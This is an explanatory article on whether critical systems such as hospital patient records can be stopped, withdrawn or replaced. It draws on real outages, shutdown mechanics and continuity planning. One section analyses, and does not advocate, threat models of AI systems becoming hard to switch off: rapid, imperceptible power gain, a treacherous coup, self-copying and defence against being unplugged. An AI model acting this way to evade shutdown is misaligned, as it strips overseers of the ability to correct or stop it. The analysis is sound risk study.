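# Shutting Down, Withdrawing and Replacing Critical Digital Infrastructure

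## The claim that critical systems can no longer be withdrawn

Critical digital infrastructure means computer systems whose loss would soon interrupt a service that people's safety or livelihood depends on. In hospitals, for example, doctors and nurses use electronic patient records to check allergies, order drugs and scans, read test results and write down what they have done. Payment networks, government offices and armed forces also rely on such systems. Since the nineteenth century, writers have argued that people can come to depend on machines so heavily that they lose the power to get rid of them. The infeasibility claim applies this argument to software, saying that society can no longer withdraw a digital system it has come to depend on. Whether that is true depends largely on what "withdraw" means and on what underlies the system.

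### What a patient record runs on

The patient-record program a nurse sees is the top of a software stack, the layers a service runs on. The database below it holds the patients' data. Both need an operating system, such as Microsoft's Windows, along with shared code libraries and security programs that clinical staff never open. All of this runs on physical servers. Anything a system needs from another system to work is a dependency. The patient-record program depends on its own lower layers, but also on electricity, network cables, and the laboratory and pharmacy systems it exchanges data with.

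Some dependencies go unnoticed until they fail. Few doctors would have said that patient records depended on Falcon, a program that guards computers against attack. On 19 July 2024 its maker, CrowdStrike, sent out a faulty update that crashed the Windows machines that installed it. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned hospitals' internet connections from outside and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. They judged that 239 of the 1,098 affected services they examined bore directly on patient care, including portals for reading records and systems for monitoring unborn babies. Although technicians had to repair each computer by hand, most hospital services recovered within six hours, while 43 stayed down for more than two days. The scans could not show whether staff had found another way to work,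 so these figures measure lost connections better than lost care.

Electricity is a more obvious and wider dependency. *When the lights went out*, a study of the Portuguese health service during the Iberian blackout of April 2025, reports that records, digital prescribing and imaging became inaccessible within minutes. Generators kept some functions running in some hospitals, while many others went back to paper. The blackout also took down the telephone and mobile networks that hospitals would have used to coordinate their response.

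A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables both the main system and its backup. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), the US health IT office's guide to outages of patient record systems, gives the example of backup tapes kept in racks right beside the live servers, where a single fire would destroy both.

### Stopping, withdrawing and replacing

Stopping a system means ending its operation, whether or not it will run again. A hospital might stop its records program on a quiet night for an upgrade and restart it before the morning round. ONC advises staff to empty the message queues between systems beforehand, because data in transit can otherwise be lost without warning to users. Restarting after a blackout is harder because everything the program depends on is also down. Engineers call this a cold start.

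Withdrawal means taking a system out of use permanently or for an open-ended period, with or without a substitute. For example, a hospital may decide to withdraw its record program if pharmacists discover that it sometimes puts one patient's doses on another patient's chart and the supplier has no date for a repair. If another program takes over the same functions, the withdrawal is also a replacement, and the cutover is the moment live work moves from the old program to the new one. In phased decommissioning, the hospital would instead retire the program in announced steps, moving departments off it one at a time.

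Two arrangements can keep care going when the main system stops. Failover switches the service to a standby copy. For a large hospital organisation, ONC describes a standby site more than 50 miles away that holds current patient data, can run the entire record and takes less than eight hours to activate. Fallback delivers the service in a different and usually poorer way. ONC recommends keeping enough paper forms in every patient area for at least eight hours of care. It also recommends a read-only copy of the record that staff can consult and print from, ideally updated at least hourly.

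Failover would help little with a withdrawal like the one above, because the standby site runs the same program and would mix up the same doses. Paper forms avoid that problem, but an eight-hour supply suits an outage that someone is already repairing. Digital Health Insights' *Would your hospital survive 48 hours without Epic?* (2026), a trade article, puts the average hospital downtime after a major IT or cyber disruption at more than four weeks. Hospitals have worked without their computers for that long, though it was hard on staff and patients.

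### How the claim took shape

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* made an early version of the claim that machines can no longer be withdrawn. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, printed it as a letter signed "Cellarius" on 13 June 1863. The letter describes machines as a new kingdom of life that develops far faster than animals or plants. People feed machines, repair them and build their successors, and every day more people spend their lives doing so. Butler expected machines to end up treating humans as humans treat horses and dogs, kindly but as subordinates. The letter ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed. If anyone objects that this is impossible, Butler argues, the objection proves that "the mischief is already done". In 1935, The Press described the letter as the most notable of Butler's contributions and noted that he later developed its ideas in the novel *Erewhon*.

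Butler has an imaginary opponent assert that destroying the machines is impossible, then draws his moral from that claim without arguing for it. The letter is at least half a joke, with its remarks on the courtship of steam engines, but the form of the argument has lasted, and so has its weak point. Butler proposes destroying all machines at once. One can agree that nobody could do that and still think that a town, given notice, could manage without any particular machine.

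Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, described how the dependence might come about. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by Ray Kurzweil and reprinted it in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Kaczynski assumes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. Either a small elite then keeps control of the machines, or the machines make their own decisions. In the second case, people delegate one decision after another because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human to make. This happens without anyone handing over power or the machines seizing it. People could still switch the machines off at that point, but "turning them off would amount to suicide".

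Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning. Joy added that complex systems have many parts that act on one another, so the effects of any change, including removing a part, are hard to predict. When he took his worries about humans merging with robots to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis seemed at peace with the prospect and replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Kaczynski thought people would become dependent through this same process of gradually getting used to things.

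The public argument that followed was mostly about whether to build such technologies at all. Joy wanted researchers to give up work on self-replicating machines. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. Neither proposal helps an organisation that already runs a system and wants to withdraw it. Part of Kaczynski's account does apply to such an organisation, because it depends on people losing the ability to do the work themselves, which an employer can check. ONC thinks it likely that many healthcare organisations employ people who do not know how to work from paper records, which supports this part of his account. It recommends training and at least one unannounced downtime drill a year. If drills work, organisations can slow or reverse the loss of skill.

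#### Sourbut's six properties

Officials at the UK Foreign Office asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether they could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. His reply, *Can't we just unplug it?*, lists six properties that make something hard to switch off, and enough of any one can be sufficient. It covers the mechanics of switching a system off and leaves aside whether an AI system would have an incentive to resist.

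Rapidity means that a thing gains power faster than people can react, as a flash flood does, even if they have the means to turn it off. Imperceptibility means that people overlook the growth in power or the harm. A treacherous coup works this way, and Sourbut thinks an AI system could too, because researchers cannot yet read a large neural network's aims from its inner workings. Defence covers weapons, hacking, propaganda, legal protection and anything else that can deter or defeat people trying to turn the thing off. Expansionism means growth and copying. Computer viruses and invasive species are hard to eradicate because they keep multiplying, and software is very easy to copy.

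A hospital's record system has little of any of these. It does have the other two properties, robustness and dependence.

Robustness comes largely from redundancy. Software engineers consider it a serious design flaw if the loss of one part can bring down the whole system, and they plan even for someone pulling out the power supply. Anyone who wants to switch off a system with many points of failure has to find and deal with each one, and Sourbut offers no clear remedy. The difficulty seems smaller for critical infrastructure than for the insurgencies and ant colonies among Sourbut's examples. A hospital knows where its standby site is, because its own staff or contractors test it (every quarter, if they follow ONC's advice), and it can shut down both sites on the same afternoon. Such redundancy protects a system against accidents and outsiders, and it hinders the owner mainly when nobody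 has kept a list of the copies or when other organisations hold them.

People call a bank "too big to fail" because other valuable things depend on it. Removing a critical system likewise damages whatever depends on it. Sourbut argues that this damage makes unplugging the system less desirable and gives those who value the damaged things a reason to fight its removal. It is then no longer clear who the "we" is that wants to unplug the system. Sourbut compares this to climate and energy, where collective action has proved difficult even though the risks are relatively clear. The same conflict can arise inside one hospital. Pharmacists who have seen the wrong doses want the program gone by evening, while the finance office, which sends out bills from the same data, wants to keep it.

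Sourbut expected dependence to be the first difficulty in unplugging AI, with emotional attachment perhaps mattering as much as economic need. The proposed remedies are to avoid relying on unproven systems or to prepare to relieve the harm a shutdown would cause. This advice makes sense only if dependence comes in degrees and people can reduce it, which Kaczynski's passage rules out.

#### Reversible in practice

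Sienicki and Sienicki, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (8 October 2026), grant that switching a computer off is often a practical and effective safeguard. But they write that the argument that people can always do so assumes they can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. An organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access yet be unable to act because it has no workable alternative. They therefore ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", regardless of any formal right to withdraw it.

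They do not think the answer is bound to be no. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and tested procedures for changing over all lower the cost of an interruption. Sienicki and Sienicki also see that redundancy cuts both ways: spare capacity can keep essential services alive during a shutdown, while extra copies of a dangerous process make it harder to interrupt. They write the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors:

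- how well people can locate the process
- how well they can observe it
- whether anyone has effective authority to act
- whether they can isolate the relevant parts
- how heavily important functions depend on the system
- how much independent fallback there is

They do not specify the function or measure any of the factors. They provide a good checklist, but no evidence yet about how real systems score on it.

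### Five claims in one

These writers have similar worries for different reasons. The claim that withdrawal is infeasible contains at least five separate claims, any of which can be true of a system while the others are false.

1. Nobody can technically stop the system. Enough robustness, defence or expansionism would make this true. It is false of a patient record that the hospital's own staff stop for upgrades.
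2. Stopping it does more harm than leaving it on. This is a comparison, so the answer changes with the harm that the running system does. A record program that mixes up doses has a much weaker case for staying on than one that is merely slow.
3. Nothing can take its place. A lot hangs on whether a substitute must do everything the old system did or only enough to prevent serious harm. Paper cannot search ten years of test results in a second, but a doctor can order penicillin on it.
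4. Replacement takes too long. Three years is too long if patients have nothing but an eight-hour supply of forms in the meantime. It may be quite acceptable if the old system can safely run until the cutover.
5. Nobody is able to organise it. The technical means may all exist while the people who would have to act lack the authority, the money or any wish to go first.

Kaczynski conflates two of these in his wording. He writes that people "won't be able to" turn the machines off, because they would die if they did. That is a claim about harm, and it leaves open whether somebody could build a substitute before turning the machines off.

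Withdrawals are often hard to organise because of money. Customers have a reason to delay when they are locked in, meaning that leaving a supplier or technology costs more than staying, even when a better one exists. Suppliers have their own reasons to delay. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are hard to persuade to turn off their revenue streams, and that AI companies explained away warning signs when they could have taken their models offline. This is a fair description of the incentive, but companies can still withdraw a system they have an incentive to keep, and two AI models did go out of use in 2026.

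### A test for each function

Continuity planners, who prepare organisations for fires, floods and computer failures, have a way to make these claims precise. They assess a system one function at a time. Minimum service is the lowest level of a function that prevents serious harm. The tolerable outage is how long the function can be without minimum service before the harm becomes unacceptable. Withdrawal is feasible for a function if the time people need to restore minimum service (*R*) is no longer than the tolerable outage (*T*), or *R* ≤ *T*. Withdrawing a whole system is feasible only if this condition holds for all its functions.

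The idea of a tolerable outage comes from ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, which calls it the "maximum tolerable period of disruption". Following the standard, the glossary in the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* defines this as the time it would take for adverse impacts to become unacceptable. BSI (2024), the British standards body, treats "maximum acceptable outage" as the same thing. Minimum service is close to the "minimum business continuity objective", a term the University of Oxford takes from the 2021 edition of the companion vocabulary, ISO 22300. ISO (2025) has since published a new edition. A business continuity objective sets the minimum by what the organisation wants to achieve, whereas minimum service sets it by harm to people.

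Hospitals already do this kind of sorting. NHS England expects them to follow the principles of ISO 22301 and reminds them that the law requires them to have continuity arrangements. Its *Business Continuity Delegate Handbook* (2023) teaches staff to rank activities by how much disruption each can tolerate. Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust's *BIA Template* (2022), a form that each hospital department fills in, defines the most urgent class as activities that staff must resume within an hour because patients may otherwise die. Other classes allow 24 and 48 hours, and the least urgent covers work that can wait 72 hours or more.

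The test leaves out the harm a system does while it runs, so a hospital might be right to withdraw a very dangerous program even when the program fails the test. Somebody also has to decide what counts as "unacceptable", and the pharmacists and the finance office may disagree.

For giving drugs in an intensive care unit, *T* might be 15 minutes. Minimum service means that a nurse can see each patient's current drugs, doses and allergies, and a doctor can write an order the pharmacy will accept. Failover to a standby site that takes close to eight hours to start does not meet the condition. Fallback can meet it. A nurse prints the drug charts from the read-only copy and a doctor writes new orders on paper. *R* might then be ten minutes, provided the forms are on the unit and staff have the emergency login, which may differ from their usual one. The printed charts could be an hour out of date.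 If the hospital is withdrawing the program because it mixes up doses, the copy may contain the same errors, so somebody has to check the charts against the patients.

A withdrawal has no fixed end, and one that is feasible in the morning becomes infeasible by the evening if the hospital has not prepared for it to last. After eight hours the forms may run out, and the read-only copy lacks any orders that doctors have written since the program stopped. To work without the program for weeks, a hospital needs more paper, more staff on each shift and one agreed place for the current drug chart.

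The hospital can go much longer without billing. Suppose it has enough cash to pay wages and suppliers for four weeks, so *T* is four weeks. Minimum service means sending out enough bills to keep paying them. Ward staff note each treatment on paper, and within two weeks a team of clerks is billing the most expensive ones by hand, so *R* is two weeks and the condition holds. Even if a new billing program took nine months to arrive, the withdrawal would still be feasible for as long as the clerks could keep enough money coming in.

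## How a large system is stopped and started again

Stopping a system is usually easier than starting it again. A single program stops in seconds, but a data centre runs thousands of programs that depend on one another, so engineers have to stop and start them in an order based on those dependencies.

### One program

Many organisations run their programs under an orchestrator, software that starts and stops programs and decides which machine each one runs on. *Pod Lifecycle*, a manual page for the widely used orchestrator Kubernetes, describes the usual shutdown sequence. The orchestrator first sends the program a request to terminate. The program then has a grace period, 30 seconds by default, to finish the requests it is handling, save its data and close its connections. When the time runs out, the orchestrator has the operating system kill whatever is still running.

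On Linux, which most servers use, a program can handle a request to stop in its own way or ignore it. But programs cannot catch, block or ignore the kill signal, according to the Linux man-pages' *signal(7)*. People who control the operating system can therefore stop an ordinary program even if it ignores the request.

A forced kill can lose data, but only data the program has not yet passed to the operating system. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory and reports success before writing it to disk. If the program is killed, the operating system still writes that data to disk a little later. If the power fails, the data in memory is lost too. Programs that must not lose data this way use a command called fsync, which waits until the data has reached the storage device. A well-built record program does this before it shows a nurse that an entry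 is saved, so a kill loses only the note the nurse is still typing.

### One machine

On most Linux servers, a program called systemd starts and stops all the others. It stops services in the reverse of the order it started them. The record program stops before the database it uses, and the database stops before the network.

Storage comes last because everything else may still need to write to it. According to the systemd manual, a small separate program takes over in the final phase. It tries to unmount the remaining file systems, which means finishing all writes to them and closing them. It also turns off the disk space used as overflow memory, detaches the storage devices and kills any remaining processes. If it cannot unmount a file system, it tries to make that file system read-only so that nothing can change it. The program has to be separate because systemd may itself still be using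 files on the disk, particularly after an upgrade, and a disk cannot be cleanly unmounted while it is in use. Larger systems have the same problem when the shutdown tool depends on what it is supposed to stop.

A power cut skips all these steps. If it interrupts the file system while a file is being moved between folders, the disk may show the file in both folders or in neither. Most modern file systems guard against this with a journal, a running record of the changes they are about to make. In *Durability*, Jones traced what two common Linux file systems, ext4 and xfs, do when a program forces its data to disk. Both wrote the file's data and the journal entry, flushed the disk's own cache, and then wrote to the journal once more. Jones interprets this last write as marking the change complete.

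After a crash, the file system reads its journal, carries out the changes marked as complete and discards the rest. This usually takes seconds and repairs the disk's structure, meaning which files exist and where they are. It cannot bring back data that was only in memory, and with common settings it does not guarantee the contents of a file that a program was writing when the system crashed. Databases keep a similar log of their own for this reason. A hospital that loses power during the morning round can therefore expect its database to come back in a consistent state, possibly without the last few entries.

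### A cluster

A cluster is a group of machines that share the work of one service. Engineers can stop one machine without users noticing if they drain it first, which means sending new requests to the other machines while it finishes its current ones. Kubernetes stops directing ordinary traffic to a copy of a program as soon as it begins to shut that copy down.

Kubernetes' *Node Shutdowns* describes a similar sequence for a whole machine. The machine stops accepting new programs, ends the ordinary programs already running, and then ends the critical ones. If an administrator allows 30 seconds and reserves 10 for critical programs, the ordinary programs get the first 20. Both settings default to zero, so a cluster does not get this orderly shutdown unless its administrators set them.

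Databases need a further step. In many clusters, one copy of the database, the leader, sets the order of all changes and the other copies follow it. Before a planned stop, the leader finishes its current changes, waits until a follower has received them and hands over leadership. If the leader stops responding without a handover, the followers have to choose a new one without being able to detect whether the old leader has failed, is slow or is cut off from the network. If it is still running, both leaders may accept drug orders for the same patient, and neither will have a complete chart.

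Fencing means cutting off a machine that may still be writing data. The crudest method is to switch off its power remotely. A gentler one is to give each new leader a higher number than the last and have the storage reject any write with an old number. The old leader can then keep sending changes without doing any damage.

Administrators, like automated systems, can wrongly conclude that a machine is off. Kubernetes lets an administrator mark a machine as out of service, and the cluster then immediately moves its storage to another machine. The manual tells administrators to check first that the machine is off and not restarting. If nobody intervenes and the cluster has been unable to remove a program from an unhealthy machine for six minutes, Kubernetes by default detaches the storage by force. Programs still running on that machine may then corrupt the data.

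Forced deletion is particularly risky when withdrawing a dangerous program. It removes the program from the cluster's list immediately, without waiting for confirmation that the program has ended. According to a Kubernetes warning, the program "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely". Its absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that it has stopped, and somebody has to check the machine itself.

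### A data centre

In a planned power-down of a whole data centre, staff first move users' traffic to other sites, if they have any, and then stop the applications, the databases and the storage, in that order. The network and the management machines stay on until near the end because staff need them to stop everything else. Cooling has to run until the servers are off.

When the power fails without warning, a system may have only minutes to respond. Meta, which owns Facebook, supplies its server racks through a tree of power devices, so a fault in one device affects only the branch below it. Meta's *Power Loss Siren* (2021) describes a warning that goes out when part of this tree fails. The affected servers switch to batteries, and the services on them use the remaining time to move their work elsewhere.

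Companies have also turned off entire data centres on purpose. Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014) reports that Facebook shut one down for a whole day, cutting tens of megawatts of power, to test its safeguards. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which engineers cut the power to entire regions (groups of data centre buildings that share power and network connections) and deliberately made no preparations. They had practised on regions not yet in use, on "shadow" copies of working regions and then on the newest and smallest working ones. The engineers eventually switched off large regions that held storage, data warehouses and AI workloads.

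Meta decided in advance that it would accept brief errors and a limited number of broken racks, but not lost data, permanent damage to the buildings or lasting effects outside the region. During the preparations, it also found that the signal to shut down services stopped the control programs that were sending it, so some services never received it and kept running. Meta solved this by letting the control programs ignore shutdown signals that come from a power failure.

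These tests are good evidence that a well-prepared owner can stop a very large system, but weaker evidence that it can stop everything at once, because Meta's other regions kept running throughout. Most of the tests covered storage and databases, and Meta was still working towards testing regions that serve live users.

A large system can be too easy to stop. In February 2017 an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other organisations, set out to remove a few servers from a storage service called S3. The engineer was following an established procedure but mistyped one input and removed more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*.

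### What a stop leaves in place

Stopping a system does not undo what it has already done. If a hospital stops its record program at noon because it mixes up doses, the wrong doses from that morning are still on the charts, and some patients have already had them. Getting back a payment that a bank has sent takes a second payment, which the other side may have to agree to. Laboratory orders, bills and emails stay with whoever received them. Restoring last night's backup would remove the wrong doses from the charts, but also every correct entry made since then.

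Actions that are under way when a system stops can cause problems after it restarts. A payment program may send an instruction and then crash before recording that it did so. After the restart, the payment is still listed as unsent, and the program may send it again. Payment systems usually give each instruction a unique number so that the receiving side can discard duplicates, and staff on both sides compare their records afterwards.

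Stopping a system creates work for people. In the hospital, somebody has to go through the log for the period when the program was faulty, find the patient charts it changed, and correct them. This may be more urgent than finding a substitute program, and it is much easier if the staff can still read the log once the program is off.

### Why starting is often harder

Most programs are written and tested while everything they need is already running. In a cold start, nothing they need is running yet, and engineers may discover dependencies nobody had noticed.

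Some of these dependencies are circular. Meta's orchestrator, Twine, starts all the other services in a region, but Twine itself consists of several services that also need something to start them. Few people would notice a circular dependency in normal operation, because the services involved are never all off at once. Meta looks for these dependencies by testing changes to the control programs before they go live. Since testing can miss new ones, it also keeps a recovery kit that can start Twine's services without Twine. In a region-wide restart, millions of services have to start and find each other without help.

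A restart can also empty a cache, which keeps recent answers in fast memory so that the database does not have to work them out again. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000. If the cache is empty after a restart, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The cache can only refill from the database's answers, and an overloaded database returns hardly any in time.

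Credentials can also expire while a system is down. Programs identify themselves to each other with digital keys and certificates, many of which last only hours or days so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. A running program renews its credentials before they expire, but one that has been off for a week may restart with credentials that every other program rejects. If the service that issues new ones is also down, engineers have another circular dependency to resolve.

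The most stubborn problem is overload that sustains itself. Bronson and colleagues, in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), called this a metastable failure and used it to explain breakdowns that engineers had given names such as "retry storm" and "death spiral". A temporary shock overloads the system, and the overload starts a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded after the shock has passed. Repairing the original fault is therefore not enough to restore service.

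Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common metastable failures are. They identified 21 and studied one more inside Twitter. At least four of the 15 major outages at AWS in the previous decade were of this kind. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In more than half of the cases, the feedback loop came from retries, the repeat requests that programs send when they get no answer. Many of the reports left out details, so Huang and colleagues had to use judgement in classifying the incidents. Companies also tend to publish reports about their worst failures, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary restart goes wrong.

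### A restart that fails under its own load

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. Each program that sends a request waits five seconds for an answer. If none comes, it tries again, up to three times. On a normal day, nearly every request succeeds on the first attempt, and a fifth of the service's capacity is unused.

Now the service goes down for a few minutes and restarts. While every attempt fails, each request arrives four times, as the original and three retries, so the load is 800 × 4 = 3,200 requests a second. The service can still process 1,000 a second, which would be more than enough for the 800 original requests if those 1,000 succeeded. But requests wait in a queue, and once 10,000 are waiting, each takes ten seconds to reach the front. By then the sender has given up and sent the request again. The service uses its full capacity on answers that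 nobody is waiting for any more, so it fails again even though nothing in it is broken.

Huang and colleagues derive a limit below which a service always recovers once the original fault is gone. In its simplest form it is

*safe load* = *capacity* ÷ *maximum amplification*

where the amplification is the number of times the feedback loop can multiply the work. (The full version also divides by any loss of capacity that the overload causes, which is left out here.) In this case the safe load is 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 requests a second.

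An operator can clear the overload by holding traffic back. Suppose the operator admits 200 new requests a second and turns the others away before they join the queue, which takes the service very little work. Even if each admitted request arrives four times, the load is only 800 requests a second, so the queue shrinks by at least 200 a second and the 10,000 waiting requests are gone within 50 seconds. After that, requests succeed at the first attempt, and each takes a quarter of the work it did before. The operator can then let in more traffic step by step until the service is handling all 800 new requests a second. If nobody had held traffic back, the service could have stayed down indefinitely with the same machines and users.

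Allowing only one retry would raise the safe load to 500 requests a second, which is still below 800. With three retries, the service would need capacity for more than 3,200 requests a second to be certain of recovering unaided at a load of 800. Few operators pay for that much capacity. Huang and colleagues point out that operators choose to run in the vulnerable range because it is much more efficient.

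A service can also enter this state without a restart. In an example from Huang and colleagues' slides, a service is receiving 700 requests a second when background work briefly cuts its capacity from 1,000 to 600. Retries double the load to 1,400. When the background work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, which is no longer enough to handle the load.

The length of a service's request queue can determine whether it recovers from an overload. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a small service that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Senders waited five seconds for a reply before retrying, up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. With room for 150 requests in the queue, the service had still not recovered half an hour later, but with room for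 only 35, it did recover. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as the senders waited, while a full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. The failure with the longer queue also occurred when they ran a dummy service on real cloud machines.

These researchers, most of whom had posts at AWS, wrote in May 2025 that engineers have become much better at recognising and reproducing metastable failures but still struggle to predict them. AWS had a serious metastable failure in October 2025.

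### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021 Facebook became unreachable. According to the company's own account, published the next day (Facebook, 2021), an engineer ran a command during routine maintenance to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. A checking tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.

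The disconnection set off a second failure. Facebook's smaller sites ran its DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. These servers were programmed to stop advertising themselves to the internet if they could not reach the data centres, on the assumption that their own connection was faulty. That assumption was sensible when one site lost contact, but this time every site lost contact at once. All the DNS servers stopped advertising themselves, so nobody could find Facebook's servers even though the DNS servers were still working.

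Facebook's engineers could not get into the data centres over the network because both the normal connection and the separate emergency one were down. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate relied on DNS and had also stopped working. According to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021), employees also lost email and internal messaging, and their digital badges no longer opened the office doors. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. To keep intruders out, it had made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment inside hard to alter, even with physical access.

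After Facebook's engineers restored the backbone, they increased the load gradually, and no further systemwide failure followed. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have endangered anything from the electrical systems to the caches. The company had practised bringing back a data centre or a region in its "storm" drills, but had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by a Meta engineer, put the outage at about six hours, while ThousandEyes' *Facebook Outage Analysis*, based on measurements from outside the company, put it at more than seven.

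Engineers seem to have spent most of that time getting to the machines. Bringing the load back, which the drills had covered, went relatively quickly. Facebook concluded that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. A social network can make that choice more easily than a hospital can, but either can keep a way into its machines that does not depend on the network being repaired.

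### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The AWS outage of October 2025 began in US-EAST-1, a group of data centres in Northern Virginia, with a failure of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that kept DynamoDB's DNS entries up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly drew up a new plan of which addresses to list. Three others, the Enactors, applied the plans, each working independently in a separate location. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force.

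On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, another Enactor had already applied a newer plan, so the slow Enactor's check was out of date. It overwrote the newer plan with its older one. The other Enactor then deleted the older plan in a routine clean-up, although that plan was now in use. This left the entry without any addresses at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and no Enactor could apply another plan. Fencing is meant to stop late writes like this. If the DNS service had compared plan numbers at the moment of writing, it would have rejected the older plan.

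Engineers had identified the problem by 12:38 am. By 1:15 am temporary fixes had restored some internal tools, and by 2:25 am all the DNS information was back. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as their computers' stored copies of the faulty entry expired. The original fault had lasted a little over two and a half hours.

The trouble then continued in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. Machines that were already running were fine, but to start a new one, a manager program needs a lease on the physical server. A lease is a temporary claim that the program has to keep renewing, and renewal depends on DynamoDB. Leases had been running out since the fault began. When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that the attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue.

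AWS called this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the managers still made no progress after the cause was gone. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it, and engineers took care not to make things worse. After trying several other measures, they began to hold back incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted selected managers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

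New virtual machines could now start, but many had no network connection because another program had a large backlog of network settings to send out. Load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines, took machines without a connection out of service when they failed a health check and put them back when they passed the next one. This switching overloaded the health-checking system, which triggered automatic failover and removed working capacity. Engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 am. The backlog of network settings was cleared by 10:36 am, and from 11:23 am engineers gradually lifted the limits on requests. EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 pm.

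Customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, were the last to recover. Credentials on some of its machines had expired during the outage, so Redshift's automation tried to replace those machines, but EC2 could not supply new ones. This left some customers' systems stuck partway through the replacement. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the DNS entry had lost its addresses.

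### Which parts of the infeasibility claim this affects

This evidence strongly suggests that owners can technically stop a critical system, despite claims that nobody can. Owners can kill any ordinary program on machines they control. Meta has cut the power to whole data centre regions, and Facebook once accidentally disconnected all its data centres with a single command. The exception is copies that an owner has lost or never controlled.

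Restarting is more relevant to the claim that stopping a system does more harm than leaving it on. A system that its operator expects to restart in ten minutes may be down for most of a day, leaving the people who depend on it without service. This is a reason for caution about stopping a system that has to come back. It also affects the test *R* ≤ *T*. Where the tolerable outage is short, as in intensive care, a hospital cannot count on a restart, so *R* has to be based on a fallback.

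A permanently withdrawn system doesn't have to be restarted, but the systems that depend on it may still fail, as EC2 did when it lost DynamoDB for two and a half hours. The owner therefore has to find and remove those dependencies first. A replacement system also starts cold, with empty caches and a full load of users if everyone moves at once. Engineers can avoid much of this by letting users in gradually, as Facebook did with its returning traffic.

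The difficulty of restarting a system may also keep people from finding out whether they could manage without it. An operator who doubts that the system will come back has good reason never to switch it off, even for a test, so the doubt remains. Meta dealt with this by starting with regions not yet in use and working up to large ones.

AWS's response to its outage is a small counterexample to the infeasibility claim. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide for an open-ended period while DynamoDB stayed in service, even though it considered this automation crucial for keeping hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date. It said it would correct the fault before turning the automation on again.

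## Redundancy and failover

Because a restart can take most of a day, operators of critical systems usually keep spare machines, copies of data or whole sites that can take over. This is called redundancy. It works well against broken hardware but badly against common-cause failures.

### Kinds of standby

Planners set two targets for each system. The recovery time objective is the longest the service should take to come back. It is a target for *R*, the time people need to restore minimum service, so it should be no longer than the tolerable outage *T*. The recovery point objective is the amount of recent data the organisation is prepared to lose, measured in time. If a hospital sets this at five minutes and its record system fails at 10:00, staff should still have every entry they saved before 9:55.

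A cold standby is little more than a copy of the data and a place to use it. After a failure, staff have to start the servers (or buy them), install the software and load the data. A warm standby has servers already running, often fewer than the main site has, but staff still have to complete some steps by hand. A hot standby is full-size and up to date, and it can take over within minutes or seconds. In an active-active arrangement, two or more sites share the live work, and if one fails, the others take over its work.

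South Korea drew up a national scheme for choosing between these arrangements after a fire stopped 709 government systems in 2025. South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (2026), in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*, a plan for rebuilding the government's computer infrastructure, proposed the following targets:

| Type of system | Example | Recovery time | Acceptable data loss | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
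| Core national | Resident registration | Up to 1 hour | None | Active-active |
| Essential public | Epidemic control | 3–12 hours | A few minutes | Standby site |
| Important administrative | Budget accounts | 1–5 days | A few minutes | Copied data only (cold standby) |
| General | Agency home pages | No target | No target | Backups at another location |

Officials and experts disagreed about these targets. One expert on the committee's task force considered 12 hours and five days too slow for systems in a commercial cloud, but hard to achieve where the government would have to buy new servers under its procurement rules. Like the targets, labels such as "hot site" and "warm site" are an unreliable guide to how quickly a system will recover. The country's National Health Insurance Service allows three hours for a "hot" site and two to four weeks for a "warm" one.

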